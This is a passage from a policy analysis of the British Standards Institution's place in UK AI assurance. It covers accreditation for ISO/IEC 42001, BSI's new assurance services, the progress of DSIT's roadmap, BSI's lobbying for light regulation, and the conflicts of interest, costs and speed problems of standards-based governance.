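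BSI has a stronger position in certifying management systems. When DSIT published the roadmap, UKAS was still running a pilot to accredit the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. That September, UKAS reported that seven certifiers, including BSI, were close to completing the pilot and 12 more had applications in progress. UKAS assessors watched audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. BSI finished first and announced its accreditation on 25 November 2025 in a press release, which ITWeb carried as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, had accredited BSI for the same work.

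UKAS judges certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A standard specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025, and experts convened by BSI contributed to it. BSI promoted the new standard with a warning about a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. The warning matches DSIT's findings on quality, but it also helps BSI sell its services as an accredited certifier.

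Accrediting firms therefore already works for this one type of assurance, although DSIT thought it premature for the market as a whole. UKAS has confirmed that BSI is competent to judge an organisation's policies and procedures for AI, but this confirmation does not extend to BSI's tests of AI models.

This distinction is easy to lose in BSI's newer services. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported three of them on 16 October 2026. They differ in what BSI examines and in whether anyone has accredited it to do so:

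| BSI service | What BSI examines | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An organisation's AI management system | UKAS, RvA and the American body ANAB |
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and supporting evidence, against the EU AI Act | RvA (temporary) |
| Adapted large language models | The model's outputs and performance, against defined criteria | None stated |
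| Product risk management | How a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product | None stated |

The biometrics service covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or categorise them by physical or behavioural traits. BSI (2026) announced the temporary Dutch accreditation in March, months before the reported launch. The service exists because EU law requires providers to show that such systems comply before selling them in the EU, as BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* explains. For these systems, EU law has created the kind of demand for BSI's services that the British government hopes will arise voluntarily.

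The other two services are voluntary. In *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI offers to test a model that a client has adapted for its own use, such as answering customers, and to judge whether its outputs are accurate, relevant and safe. In *AI Risk Management Assessment*, BSI describes a review of a single product against the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk. Like a management-system audit, this review need not measure how often the product makes mistakes.

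BSI advertises both with the words "Triple accredited Certification Body for ISO/IEC 42001". This is accurate, but it refers to the first row of the table, and a hurried buyer could easily think it covers the test too.

### Delivery by late 2026

The clearest result of the roadmap so far is the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which started work in June 2026, nine months after DSIT promised it. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. BSI is a founding core member, along with UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the effects of AI on society) and two independent experts, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. No consumer group or trade union is a core member. techUK leads a separate Industry Advisory Group to represent companies that build, buy and use AI, according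 to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

BCS lists what the consortium is to produce in its first year, which runs to about June 2027:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who sign up to it
- a statement of the information that assurers need for each type of check
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with EU and American practice
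- recommendations on how the profession should develop

techUK noted that by late September 2026 work on the first three was under way, but the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. BCS, which leads the consortium, has campaigned for a register and would be an obvious candidate to run it. This gives BCS an interest in the outcome, much as BSI has an interest in certification.

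The National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to apply the science of measurement to AI testing, which lacks common measures. Crick (2026) pointed out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a test result depends on the data and conditions of the test, and may not hold in a workplace with different data or less human oversight. The centre is at an early stage. In September it asked for evidence by 9 October on which testing problems it should tackle first.

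The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is behind schedule. DSIT intended it to pay for new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable AI systems, and said the first round would open in spring 2026. In late September techUK was still inviting views on what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". Crick says the measurement centre is part of the fund, so some of the £11 million may go to the laboratory, leaving less for assurance firms. The government has not published a breakdown.

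## What BSI has asked of government, and the objections

BSI has asked ministers for light regulation of AI and much greater use of standards. Scott Steedman, its director-general for standards, gave its fullest recent evidence on the subject in June 2025 to a Lords inquiry into how science and technology companies grow, but that evidence barely mentions AI. BSI's requests about AI are spread across a parliamentary briefing, press statements and a reply to a regulator.

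### Requests about AI

On 14 March 2022, Steedman argued before the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, for as little regulation as possible and a "market structure that delivers public trust through assurance". Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) contains his statement. Under his proposal, the law would prevent harm to the public or the environment and allow everything else. Government and industry would decide together which uses of AI needed rules, which needed only guidance, and which they could leave to the market. He gave no test for deciding which of these categories a use such as CV screening would fall into.

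The group's own recommendations were firmer. It said regulation was "definitely required", with standards to support it, because self-regulation does not work with AI. BSI was one of the group's sponsors and was still a supporter when the group took evidence on the white paper the following year, according to Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023). None of the six witnesses came from BSI.

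When BSI published ISO/IEC 42001 in the UK in January 2024, Steedman presented the standard as something firms could use while ministers decided how to regulate AI. He said in The Independent's *First international guideline on AI safety published by UK standards body* (2024) that organisations were already using AI widely "despite the lack of an established regulatory framework". A month later, Matilda Rhode, BSI's lead on AI and cybersecurity, warned in Innovate UK Business Connect's *Navigating a nebulous AI governance landscape* (2024) against both "knee-jerk reactions such as bans on technology" and releasing AI without adequate safety measures.

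BSI went further in its response to Ofcom's plan of work for 2026–27, writing that standards can support regulation or serve "as an alternative to regulation". The best example in its response is a standard that supports a law. ISO/IEC 27566-1, an international standard that British experts initiated, sets out a framework for checking people's ages online, which services can use to meet their child-safety duties under the Online Safety Act. The standard sets no age limits, so the law and the regulator have to set them, and hiring software still has no comparable limit.

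BSI also told Ofcom that two new AI standards were needed. One, on AI literacy, would set out the minimum people must be told so they know they are dealing with AI, and cover how they can contest what it does. The other would cover consumer protection across all uses of AI. BSI can start work on either without a minister's approval, but a standard carries more weight if a regulator helps to write it and then recommends it. BSI invited Ofcom to take part. It also argued for more investment in programmes like BridgeAI, an Innovate UK scheme that helps businesses adopt AI and in which BSI is a partner.

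### Requests about standards in general

Steedman complained to the Lords that Britain has good institutions but uses them poorly. According to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Financing and scaling UK science and technology* (2025), he described the quality infrastructure as "a kind of middleware between legislation, regulation and the market". Middleware is software that connects other programs. For AI, this would mean that Parliament set an aim, such as hiring without unfair discrimination, and that standards and tests gave suppliers a way to show they had met it. Steedman said neither government nor industry was using the infrastructure "systemically" to deliver growth. He contrasted Britain's fragmented system with China's, which a single large agency runs.

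Steedman wanted government to use its buying power. He recalled that about ten years earlier, officials had told the construction industry to agree common data standards for digital building models or have them imposed. The industry produced a PAS, which later became the international standard ISO 19650, and he said nearly all of the UK infrastructure sector now uses it. A department buying recruitment software could do something similar by requiring every bidder to report selection rates in the same way. That would need no new law, though it would bind only firms that want public contracts.

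Steedman also described approved bodies as "a kind of coregulator". These are private organisations that the government authorises to check high-risk products, such as medical devices, before they go on sale. In AI, an approved body could keep a product off the market by refusing it a certificate, which no voluntary assurer can do. This works for medical devices because the law forbids selling the riskier ones without a certificate. Co-regulation of AI would therefore need the kind of statute that ministers have so far avoided. BSI is an approved body for medical devices and would be a natural candidate to do the same for AI.

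Steedman's most unusual suggestion, which came from conversations with interested officials, was a process that BSI would run but that government or another client could steer. He thought it might suit security, where a sponsor might want to be "a bit more directive" than full stakeholder engagement allows. For AI, ministers could set the level of protection and leave a committee to work out the tests. This would supply the missing hiring threshold if ministers were willing to choose one. But a standard written to ministers' instructions would no longer be a consensus of the people it affects, and BSI relies on that consensus when it argues that standards are legitimate.

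### Which requests became policy

| What BSI wanted | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Minimal, risk-based AI regulation (2022) | No general AI law; existing regulators apply the white paper's principles |
| An AI Standards Hub that lasts (2022) | Still active when BSI wrote to Ofcom; public funding unclear |
| Government purchasing that encourages the use of standards (2025) | DSIT had hoped to build its AI self-assessment tool into procurement, but left the tool out of its 2025 roadmap |
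| Wider use of private bodies in regulation (2025) | No AI law for such bodies to apply |
| Better co-ordination between departments (2025) | BSI, UKAS and NPL all deal with BIST, but AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office |

The closest match between BSI's requests and government policy is on light regulation, but it is poor evidence of influence. The government had published its National AI Strategy six months before Steedman spoke to the parliamentary group, and he was largely praising a course that ministers had already chosen. He did have access to the people who chose it, since his biography in the Big Innovation Centre briefing lists him as a member of an expert group that advised the culture department on delivering the strategy. No public record shows what he changed there. The reorganisation of July 2026 brought some of the co-ordination he wanted, but as part of a new prime minister's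 wider changes to Whitehall.

DSIT's decision in the 2025 roadmap to start with individual assurers rather than certification suggests that BSI's influence has limits.

### BSI's figures on AI failures

BSI supports its case with surveys. Its *Human by Design* (2026), published in November, reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and that only 38% have an AI governance programme. Both figures come from a companion report, *The cost of AI failure*, which *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) dates to October. The research included a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries or regions and seven sectors, which presumably produced the figures. BSI also commissioned the consultancy Alma Economics to study the potential economic costs of failure.

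The 75% figure is hard to interpret because BSI does not define failure alongside it. A chatbot that misquotes a delivery date and a hiring tool that rejects qualified women could both count. The figure is also international, so it does not show how often AI fails in Britain. Business leaders may also not hear about every fault. BSI acknowledges a similar weakness in its findings on training, because it polled leaders and not their employees, "who may tell a different story".

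A year earlier, BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) had warned of a "governance gap", based on two polls of more than 850 senior leaders and an AI-assisted analysis of over 100 annual reports. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) reported that 24% of leaders had an AI governance programme. The rise from 24% to 38% is too large to be sampling error alone, but a different mix of countries or company sizes could account for part of it.

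In the 2025 research, 54% of leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. This suggests possible demand for assurance, which DSIT also wanted to see, but does not show that assurance works. To show that, BSI would need to compare similar firms with and without governance programmes and find that those with programmes had fewer or less serious failures.

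### BSI's interest in the policy

BSI gains when policy relies on standards, because it sells them, trains people to use them and certifies firms against them. Its publicity often does not distinguish between these roles. In another report, *Trust in AI*, BSI cited three things as proof of its commitment to safe AI: the launch of ISO/IEC 42001, its role in the AI Standards Hub, and its progress towards becoming a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an approved body. Only the last is plainly commercial, but a certifier benefits from all three. When BSI published research on AI accountability in July 2026, its *AI governance moves from ICT teams to the boardroom* (2026) described the organisation as a "global professional services company" and did not mention in its opening lines that BSI is the national standards body.

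BSI replies that it does not decide what standards contain. Steedman told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that "BSI does not make standards" and that its job is to invite others to take part, as a "neutral" party. BSI can also point to the ring fence between its standards and commercial work. UKAS provides a separate check on certification by applying ISO/IEC 17021-1. This standard requires a certifier to identify and control threats to its impartiality. It also bars the certifier from offering consultancy on management systems, since an auditor could otherwise approve procedures that a colleague had designed.

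These safeguards cover how BSI writes standards and audits clients, but not its advice to ministers. A standard can be fair and honestly applied even where the government should have passed a law or required a product test instead. UKAS is not well placed to point this out, since it earns fees from the organisations it accredits and benefits when accredited certificates become more important. The safeguards also do not remove the common problem that clients choose and pay their certifier.

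The conflict does not prove that BSI's advice is wrong. A certifier interested only in sales would probably have asked for compulsory checks, which EU law now requires for some biometric systems, but in 2022 Steedman asked for minimal regulation. At the same meeting, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce also saw a use for BSI and suggested that government consider "a kite-marking or BSI validation initiative" for AI ethics frameworks, though Rolls-Royce had its own framework to promote. Ministers have good reason to listen to BSI on how to write a workable standard, but when deciding how much protection they can safely leave to standards, they need advice from someone with less to gain.

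### Cost to small firms

Sara El-Hanfy, then head of AI at the public funding agency Innovate UK, wrote in the Innovate UK Business Connect article that following complex AI standards can require expert knowledge and "substantial investments". These costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If preparing for a certificate and paying for the audit cost £20,000, a supplier with annual sales of £200,000 would spend 10% of its revenue. A firm with sales of £200 million would pay more, because larger organisations need longer audits, but far less than 10% of its revenue. If big customers start to insist on certificates, small suppliers could lose contracts even when their software is better.

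When Lord Ranger asked about cost and pace in the Lords, Steedman talked about faster ways to write standards and did not address the price. Elsewhere, BSI has answered concerns about cost by pointing small firms to BridgeAI and to the AI Standards Hub, which has a searchable database of standards. It is also developing digital tools to make the documents easier to use. Finding the right standard is difficult. Baroness Willis, an Oxford professor with a spin-out company, told Steedman that nobody had ever mentioned standards or BSI to her. But a searchable database does not help firms pay for an audit. More public money for support schemes would also bring BSI new customers.

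### Who has time for committees

Steedman told the Lords that about 14,000 people from across the UK take part in writing standards and that the country probably needs 20,000. He saw "no barrier at all" to entrepreneurs joining. No rule excludes them, but a company with five engineers loses a fifth of its technical staff whenever one of them attends a meeting, while a large developer can employ someone mainly to attend. Steedman acknowledged that travel to international meetings is a perennial problem. He added that some countries send many experts because controlling a standard helps their own industries.

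BSI funds the Consumer & Public Interest Network to represent consumers, with additional support from the business department. Its members are trained volunteers who sit on British committees and join UK delegations abroad. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation* points to BSI's arrangements for consumers as a way for public concerns to reach the people who write standards. In a position paper on AI, the network asks for, among other things, datasets as free from bias as possible and easy ways to challenge a decision. Its volunteers have some leverage because consensus in standards work means that no important group maintains its opposition to a text. They can delay a bad clause, but they depend on paid specialists from industry for much of the technical drafting. Job applicants, who are not quite consumers, may have nobody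 on the committee to represent them.

### Speed

IRSG, a financial-services group, supported technical standards in its response to the 2023 white paper but asked for "clear deadlines" for publishing them. The concern was reasonable, because AI can change while a standard is being drafted. The draft international standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, was open for public comment when Steedman addressed the parliamentary group in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT before ISO and IEC published the standard in February 2023. General advice on managing risk holds up fairly well through such a change, but a test designed for one kind of model may not.

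Steedman replied that BSI now has quicker methods. A small group using BSI Flex can produce a document to try out within four weeks and revise it in further four-week rounds. He also cited a set of principles on net-zero emissions, which more than 1,200 people from 100 countries agreed in six months under BSI's leadership. But in June 2025, more than two years later, the principles were still being developed into an international standard that firms could be certified against. AI guidance has likewise arrived well before anything an assessor can use to pass or fail a product.

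Speed also makes participation harder, since a small firm or a consumer volunteer can easily miss a four-week round. Steedman floated "consortia-style standards", with lighter governance than the formal system. In the same session he blamed past failures in telecoms on governments that had left industry "entirely to its own devices" in writing standards. Leaving AI standards to a consortium of developers could repeat that mistake.

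Baroness Young asked about the opposite danger, that a standard agreed too early might discourage unusual ideas. Steedman answered that early standards mostly settle terminology and that the people who wrote them can change them. He gave the example of plastic electronics, where companies turned to standards too late and then struggled to agree what they were buying from one another. His answer is convincing for terminology, but less so once customers have written a standard into their contracts, because a supplier with a better method must then persuade each of them to accept it.
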